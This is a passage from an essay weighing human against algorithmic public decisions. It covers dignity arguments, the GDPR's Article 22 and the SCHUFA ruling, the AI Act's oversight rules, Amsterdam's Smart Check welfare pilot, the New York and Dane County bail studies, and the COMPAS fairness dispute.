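The argument that depends least on accuracy comes from Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, who holds that something is lost when a machine decides, even if human experts would have agreed with every answer. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect due to people simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, Susienka argues, this respect requires a person who understands what the sentence will mean for the defendant, endorses it and tells him so. A machine can produce the same sentence, but it cannot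 take responsibility for imposing it. The duty is strongest in existing relationships, such as a judge's with a defendant or a doctor's with a patient.

Huq denies that people generally find human decisions more dignified. An official in a crowded court or welfare office may judge someone in minutes, dislike her or discuss her failings in front of strangers. An impersonal machine might spare her that. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. Coglianese adds that eBay uses an automated tool to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

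Susienka could accept these replies, because they show only that a careless human hearing fails to respect people, and a careful one may still have value. The eBay example is also a poor guide to decisions about prison, because a buyer with a faulty camera isn't asking anyone to recognize what is about to happen to his life.

A bigger difficulty is that human decisions may lead to more mistakes. Suppose that leaving bail to judges instead of a formula gave every defendant a judge's attention, but meant that ten more harmless people in every thousand waited for trial in jail. Susienka allows that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone from a group that courts have treated badly may prefer one. She shows that something real is lost when a machine decides, but not how many additional mistakes are worth accepting to avoid that loss.

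Much of the loss may be avoidable without giving up the accuracy. A doctor who relies on a laboratory test can still sit with the patient, explain the result and take responsibility for the treatment. A judge with good grounds for trusting a forecast could do the same. A signature alone would not be enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which a human referee would sign or revise. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, which would hardly give the referee time to weigh what the decision means for the claimant.

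Susienka also worries about what happens to the people who stop deciding. Judges who impose a penalty in person have to keep asking whether the law behind it is just. Handing their cases to a machine could remove an early warning of bad laws, even if the machine applied those laws perfectly. Mercy raises a similar problem. Huq says nobody has a right to mercy, since it is discretionary by definition. But a defendant might have a right to appear before someone capable of it.

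### Someone to answer for the decision

A citizen harmed by a public decision should be able to find a person who will explain it, accept criticism and put it right. A machine can't do this, and its makers, buyers and users can each blame the others. This argument holds however accurate the system is, because even an excellent one will make some mistakes.

A person can answer for decisions without making each one. The director of a benefits agency could answer for a formula as she does for a printed rulebook, provided she can change or withdraw it. Having a junior official oversee the machine may even make matters worse. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe that such officials can become "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, they take the blame for a system they only partly control.

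### Questions of fact and questions of what is right

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that whether a person or a machine should decide depends on the kind of question. Anyone would want the more accurate tool to decide whether a tumour is cancerous, he says, but people should decide what we ought to do. He gives immigration policy as an example of the second kind, because the answer depends on what a society values. Even Coglianese makes an exception for fundamental value choices.

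Most public decisions contain both kinds of question, a forecast and a threshold for acting on it. A legislature can set the threshold in advance and have a machine apply it. Schneier himself imagines people working out the rules while machines implement them and send back the hard cases. His distinction explains why an engineer should not choose the threshold, but it does not show that a human must decide every case.

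A human has to decide where the rules leave a question of value open. If a claimant broke a benefit condition to sit with her dying father, someone has to judge whether that was a good enough reason, because more data about other claimants would not settle the question.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law has gone furthest in turning these arguments into a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express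 their view and contest the decision. The regulation does not cover criminal investigations.

The word "solely" might let an organization escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities therefore requires the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance sets no standard for how often this person should catch errors, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that the law provides no way to judge the quality of a human review.

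The EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a bank with a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA said that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed her the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR, since the bank had a human in the process and the agency had made no decision. The Court also read Article 22 as banning such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

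The Court of Justice considered what happens in practice rather than the official label, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016) when it barred judges from treating a risk score as the determinative factor. But the Court of Justice did not define "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement between officials and a score does not prove that they draw strongly on it. In Dane County, judges who never saw the bail recommendation still made the decision it recommended about 70% of the time. Measuring reliance requires comparing officials' decisions with and without the score.

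In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to reasons. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the competing interests.

### Article 14 and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed and used. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, cover "high-risk" uses, which include some tools that decide access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under Article 14, the makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate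 article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 gives the overseer powers but gives the person affected no right to a human decision. It also depends on people being able to oversee AI systems effectively, which Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned predictions that an individual will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime remain lawful.

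The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Stand-alone systems, including those for access to essential services, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Only one of the harmonized standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

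Public bodies may have even longer. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A welfare agency could therefore use an existing system for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

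### The British rule since 2025

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules by replacing it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. An organization may now make significant decisions by machine alone on almost any lawful ground, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

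The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires organizations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For most decisions, Britain has moved from a general ban with exceptions towards a right to contest. Huq's arguments are stronger against the ban than against the right to contest, so the change is defensible in principle, but it puts more of the burden on the person affected, who has to understand the notice and ask for help.

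It is less clear whether either version protects someone whom a model only selects for a benefit review. An official decides the outcome, and the selection itself may not count as a significant decision, no matter how unpleasant the review is.

### What the public wants

In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. This shows support for a right to contest AI decisions, but someone who wants that right can still be content for a machine to decide first. People also don't always prefer humans in public office. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which she takes partly as a sign that people mistrust each other. Both surveys predate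 the widespread use of chatbots, so opinion may have changed since.

Following public preferences can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to relying on human judgment. Huq reports that the city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

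## The case for settling first whether the machine belongs there

Defenders of the formula and defenders of the human decision both argue about what should happen once an official has a machine's answer. A third group thinks the agency should find out whether a tool is reliable and predicts the right thing before adopting it. If the tool fails on either count, letting an official overrule it may not help much.

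### Green's 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents about the role people should play when governments use algorithms. Ten of them concern already controversial risk tools used in American criminal justice and in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen emphasize an official's freedom to overrule the machine. For example, the company behind COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, tells staff to override it where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to have the authority to disagree, understand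 how the tool works, and routinely weigh everything else relevant to the case.

### Two flaws

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. He reads the research as showing that officials often follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and that explanations and training do not solve the problem. It is also odd for an agency to adopt a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot the tool's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

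Green's evidence is a good reason to make an agency show that its own staff can oversee the tool, but it does not prove that oversight must fail. An official who predicts worse on average may still notice a decisive fact that the tool misses, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green also thinks the policies have contradictory aims. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. A court could let the score decide close cases, but it would then have to determine whether COMPAS is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in prison longer. It could avoid that question by appealing to the judge's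 discretion instead.

His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad tools look acceptable and shifts the blame for them to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief and the companies had given them a tool with that record.

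Green adds that even perfect oversight would have a drawback, because it would make it harder to argue that the police should not use facial recognition at all. This argument will persuade only people who think a tool is unjust however accurate it is. If a tool's only fault is that it makes mistakes, a reviewer who catches them is an improvement.

### Justification, then approval

Green would replace reliance on case-by-case review with institutional oversight, in two stages. The agency first writes a justification for using the tool. It must check that the use does not cross a "red line", which would make the use wrong however accurate the tool was. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool must be open to inspection and have passed rigorous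 tests for the task, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm. The table gives Green's answers.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool used only as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the machine | Mainly or only people, with the tool used only as far as research shows a benefit |

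If people and the tool will work together, the agency needs evidence that the combination does better than people alone. Green suggests running quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with practitioners, and monitoring overrides once the tool is in use.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has done this for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting followed by a city council vote. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to public comments. This is a weaker check because the agency can go ahead once it has responded to the objections.

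Green warns, much as Grove and Meehl would, that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

Green suggests that machine learning may suit "pure prediction problems". Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt that public agencies have many of these. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain and its use is obvious. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem like this.

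"Against Predictive Optimization" uses its title term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone acts on the prediction. Its argument therefore doesn't cover coded eligibility rules. The paper draws 47 possible examples from 387 articles and reports, and studies eight in detail, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. It raises seven objections and argues that no technical fix removes any of them without losing what made the system attractive. But some of the problems look much easier to fix than others.

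A mismatch between the data behind a tool and the place that uses it is largely fixable. Some places that use the PSA, the bail tool from Dane County, have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind it. The tool's thresholds therefore lead courts there to detain too many people, but a county with good local records could reset them.

Whether an agency can fix a poor target depends on what it can measure. The tool ImpactPro chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But Wang and colleagues point out that people with poor access to care can be very ill and still cost little. A health system could look for a measure closer to illness, but a court can't do the same for crime because nobody has a record of every offence.

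Two more objections can be met, but meeting them has drawbacks. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. A decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a person more likely to reoffend. Finding out what works takes an experiment and possibly years of waiting for results. Building the decision's effect into the forecast is not enough, because doing so often leads to undesirable outcomes, according to *prediction performativity and potential outcomes*. If a jobcentre gives up on people with high risk scores, a model that accounts for this will predict their unemployment very well and help to cause it.

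People also need a way to contest decisions, which requires explanations, access to their data and staff to hear appeals. Wang and colleagues argue that meeting these requirements uses up the savings developers advertise. They may be right, but a tool that costs as much as the officials and makes fewer mistakes could still be worth having.

People also change their behaviour to suit a score. An American proposal would have allocated kidneys by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant. It failed partly because it gave patients less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys gave out younger would have had a better chance of getting a transplant. Designers can leave out facts that people can manipulate, but the tool then judges people more by things they cannot change.

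No model can fully answer the last two objections. Some events are unpredictable because nothing has determined them yet, such as a crime committed on the spur of the moment. And when the outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool cannot be fair in every sense at once. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims in one group contain mistakes and 100 of 1,000 in another. A model catches 60% of the mistakes in each group, and 60% of the claims it flags in each group do contain mistakes. It then wrongly flags 120 of the 700 correct claims in the first group (17%) but only 40 of the 900 in the second (4%).

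These limits also apply to officials. They can't foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime, and the arithmetic is the same if a caseworker does the flagging. The two objections are therefore reasons to rely less on forecasts rather than to prefer a human forecaster. Wang and colleagues suggest, for instance, helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must justify them and critics need not prove harm each time. They found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in all eight systems. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all of the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They also test each system against its developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but a tool can fall short of those claims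 and still perform better than the officials it replaces. They acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed tool may be legitimate if nothing else would avoid its problems without causing other serious harm. Alternatives often exist, including published categories and simple formulas a clerk can calculate by hand. They also suggest lotteries among qualified applicants, though not for bail.

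### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most governments in trying to meet such objections. Caseworkers there decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to do the first screening, because it wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to.

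The developers chose a model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and had it use 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. In its entry in the national register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. The city would also train staff to use the model's output and give them work instructions meant to prevent automation bias. Green would also have asked for evidence that the checks worked.

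The city's data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to it, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed some variables in response to the council's criticisms, but the city continued the project.

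The city measured fairness mainly by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the first test, on past applications. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had made errors and less to those in which non-Western applicants had. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

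In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations had increased, while the chance of each uncovering a problem had barely changed. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

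The model probably caused extra investigations because its threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women alike.

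The project's manager wanted about one more year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain it could prevent discrimination, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's experience supports Green's demand for testing, but it also shows that a justification on paper can settle little, because the retrained model had passed its tests and only live use revealed the problem. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. It would make sense to approve a small trial first and require a second approval once the results are in.

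### What the city went back to

After the pilot, caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's own figures had shown that they too were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. By the time the journalists published their account in June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in the process several times.

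The most serious problem with putting the burden of proof only on the machine is that the existing system's mistakes continue by default. Green notes that rejecting a tool need not mean keeping things as they are, but in Amsterdam it did. An agency should therefore run the same tests on its present process and publish both sets of results. It can also look for uses in which mistakes do less damage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam to stop, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Someone flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

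Public approval may not reflect a tool's quality. Flint's residents pushed their city into dropping a tool that worked. Benefit claimants are a minority almost everywhere, and voters who resent paying for their benefits might approve a harsh and inaccurate model. In Amsterdam, the claimants' council judged the risk of discrimination better than the official bodies and consultants who approved the project. But the council also objected to processing so much personal data, and that objection would have applied even if the pilot had gone perfectly. If the council had had a veto in March 2022, the project would have ended before the first test, and the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

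The elected city council learned of Smart Check only shortly before the pilot. By then officials had already decided what "fair" would mean and which groups' treatment to correct. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, argued that questions such as what counts as bias are political. No accuracy test can determine how a city should distribute wrongful investigations among its residents, so elected representatives should decide that openly. The council would still have needed the results of a trial to judge whether the model flags the right people.

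## Do risk scores beat judges at bail and sentencing?

Researchers still disagree about whether risk scores beat judges, partly because courts can't check what a jailed person would have done if released. A study of New York City estimated that an algorithm could reduce jailing by about two-fifths without any increase in crime. But in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a score did not improve bail decisions, and relying on the score alone would probably have led to more needless cash bail.

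On forecasting alone, the evidence favours the scores. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, directly compared the tools with unstructured judgments and found that the tools predicted offending significantly better. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that 89% of the studies behind earlier reviews had serious flaws, and that many used legal decisions as a stand-in for forecasts. A judge may release someone she expects to shoplift again because she doesn't think shoplifting justifies jail, so her decision doesn't reliably show what she predicted.

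### What nobody can observe

Suppose a court's judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300. An algorithm would make the same decision for 800 of the defendants, but it would detain 100 of those the judges released and release 100 of those they detained. Court records show that 40 of the 100 people it would newly detain missed a court date, so detaining them would have prevented 40 absences. The records can't show how many of the 100 people it would newly release would have missed a court date, because they were in jail.

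A researcher could look for released defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal records, find that 10% of them missed court, and assume the same rate for the 100 detained people. The algorithm would then prevent 40 absences and cause 10. But the judges may have detained these people for reasons that are not in the data, such as a remark about leaving the state, so the records can't show whether that assumption is right. If 60 of the detained people would have missed court, using the algorithm would mean 20 more absences overall.

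This problem, called selective labels, also affects how developers build an algorithm, since they can train it only on people whom judges released.

### New York's lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around the problem. They used about 750,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there are supposed to decide based on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). The judges released about three in four defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and his co-authors trained a machine-learning model to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

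Their method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss court, so her 100 extra detentions prevent 31 absences. The algorithm then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. Because all 900 were released, the researchers know who missed court and don't have to guess how detained people would have behaved. If 50 of the algorithm's 100 choices missed court, detaining them would have prevented 50 absences, compared with 31 for the strict judge's 100 extra detentions.

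Comparing lenient judges with stricter ones is fair only if they hear similar cases, which is plausible in New York because the court's schedule largely determines which judge hears which case. Starting from the decisions of the most lenient fifth of judges, the algorithm could match the results of the next most lenient fifth with about half as many additional detentions as those judges ordered.

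The judges seem to have treated many high-risk defendants as if they were low-risk. They released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges detained more of the riskiest defendants, but they also jailed many whom the algorithm ranked much lower. The researchers also built a model of the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges, much as Goldberg's models of clinicians had done better than the clinicians.

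The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, though violent crime and racial disparities in jailing also fell in the simulation. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved by looking at released defendants who were similar on paper.

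Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, later examined New York's judges with a method designed to account for information that researchers cannot see. He estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This makes it hard to argue that the New York result is due only to missing data.

### The Dane County trial

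In the Dane County trial, whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation was decided at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime.

Nobody can observe how many people received cash bail needlessly, but randomization lets researchers measure whether that number changed. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. This number should be about the same in both halves because defendants were assigned at random. If 600 people get signature bonds and commit no crime when the judge decides alone, but only 590 do when she sees the score, then ten more people must have received cash bail needlessly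 when she saw the score.

They found no significant change in the judge's overall error rate or in either kind of error. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Nor was there evidence that the judge was good at picking out the recommendations that deserved to be overruled. (How officials use that power more generally is a separate question.)

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been followed in every case. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, they could see whether the person went on to offend. When the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, they could not see what the person would have done on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA would have led to substantially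 more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. It would not clearly have led to fewer signature bonds for people who then offended.

Whether that makes the judge preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge is the better choice if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Under the formula given earlier for weighing errors, someone who set the ratio at 1.78 would impose cash bail only when the chance of a new crime was above 64%. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and could not show that the PSA was better at any of them. For white defendants and for women, the comparison was inconclusive at every ratio.

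They also looked for cases in which the advice might help. The best rule they found was to show the judge the PSA only when it gave fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime and also flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

As an illustration, the researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also chose cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because much stronger ones are now available and this one was given only a short list of facts, with no police report or account of the hearing.

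The analysis also uses interim data from only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method rather than their final results. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report, also found no benefit. The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. There was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness either.

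The PSA changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the PSA. Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why this made no difference to outcomes. People with high scores did not misbehave much more often than people with low ones, so the PSA was a poor guide to risk in Dane County. Cash bail also seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even a perfect score could have prevented misconduct by at most that share of defendants.

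This also complicates the comparison between the judge and the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if he would also have offended after paying bail. They acknowledge that a full assessment should consider what happens under both decisions. If bail rarely prevents crime, many of the decisions they count as correct helped no one.

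### Why the studies disagree

The New York and Dane County results can both be right. The New York algorithm was a flexible model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases from the city where it was tested, while the PSA is a simple points system that is the same everywhere. A court that cites the New York study to justify adopting the PSA is relying on evidence about a different tool.

The New York researchers also compared the algorithm with judges while holding either the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed. In Dane County, however, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so a bad threshold may explain part of the PSA's poor performance. Suppose a judge imposes cash bail on 200 people in every 1,000, while a score's recommendations would impose it on 300. Even if the score ranks people by risk better than the judge does, following the recommendations may cause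 more needless bail because 100 more people would face it. Dane County could have fixed this by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations, but the scores would still have been only weakly linked to people's behaviour.

The decisions differ too. Jail prevents a person from missing court or committing most crimes, while cash bail only discourages both, since some people pay it and go free. The New York algorithm also replaced the judges, whereas the PSA only advised them. Even an excellent score would have little effect as advice if judges ignored it when it was right.

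The New York study is good evidence that many judges rank defendants badly and that a well-built local model could do better. It doesn't show that a court using such a model would get the simulated gains. Testing that would require running the Dane County experiment with a tool as good as New York's.

In January 2020, New York began releasing people arrested for most nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their estimated risk. Yale Scientific reported a projection that this reform could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 43%, almost the same as the reduction in the algorithm's simulation. The projection included no assurance that crime would stay level, and legislators later narrowed the reform. The comparison between judges and algorithms leaves out this option. Julia Dressel, a computer scientist who has studied risk scores, welcomed the reform because she thinks pretrial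 decisions "shouldn't be based on someone's risk".

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool whose scores courts have used for bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table is based on figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts medium and high scores as "higher risk".

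| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test. A judge looking at a score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and Black and white defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at about the same rate, as the bottom row of the table shows.

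Both sides had the arithmetic right. As in the earlier example of two groups of benefit claims, the false positive rate depends on the base rate as well as on the score:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of people labeled higher-risk who reoffend, and *s* is the share of reoffenders who were labeled higher-risk. If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives.

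In Broward County, 61% of the defendants COMPAS labelled higher-risk reoffended, and 63% of those who reoffended had been labelled higher-risk. If both figures had held for Black and white defendants alike, then at the base rates in the table, COMPAS would still have wrongly labelled as higher-risk about 42% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of white defendants who did not. The gap would have shrunk from 21 percentage points to 16, so most of it comes from the difference in base rates.

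Suppose the county had instead made both error rates the same for Black and white defendants, at the overall levels of 32% for people who did not reoffend and 37% for those who did. About 67% of Black defendants with a higher-risk label would then reoffend, compared with 56% of white defendants with the same label. A judge who interpreted the label the same way for everyone would be treating different risks as equal. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg with two colleagues, proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable except in special cases.

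Neither measure is right for every purpose. If a score is to inform a judge, it should mean the same thing for everyone, or she will misread it. But someone who would never have reoffended may reasonably care more about his chance of being treated as dangerous than about whether the label is equally reliable for everyone. How much the unequal false positive rates matter depends on what the court does with the label. The burden is small if the court only sends a reminder about court dates, but if it jails people, the burden on Black defendants who would not have reoffended is serious, even if nobody designed the score badly.

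The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on records of arrests or charges. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. A score could then be equally reliable for both groups in predicting future arrests while overstating how many Black defendants would commit a crime.

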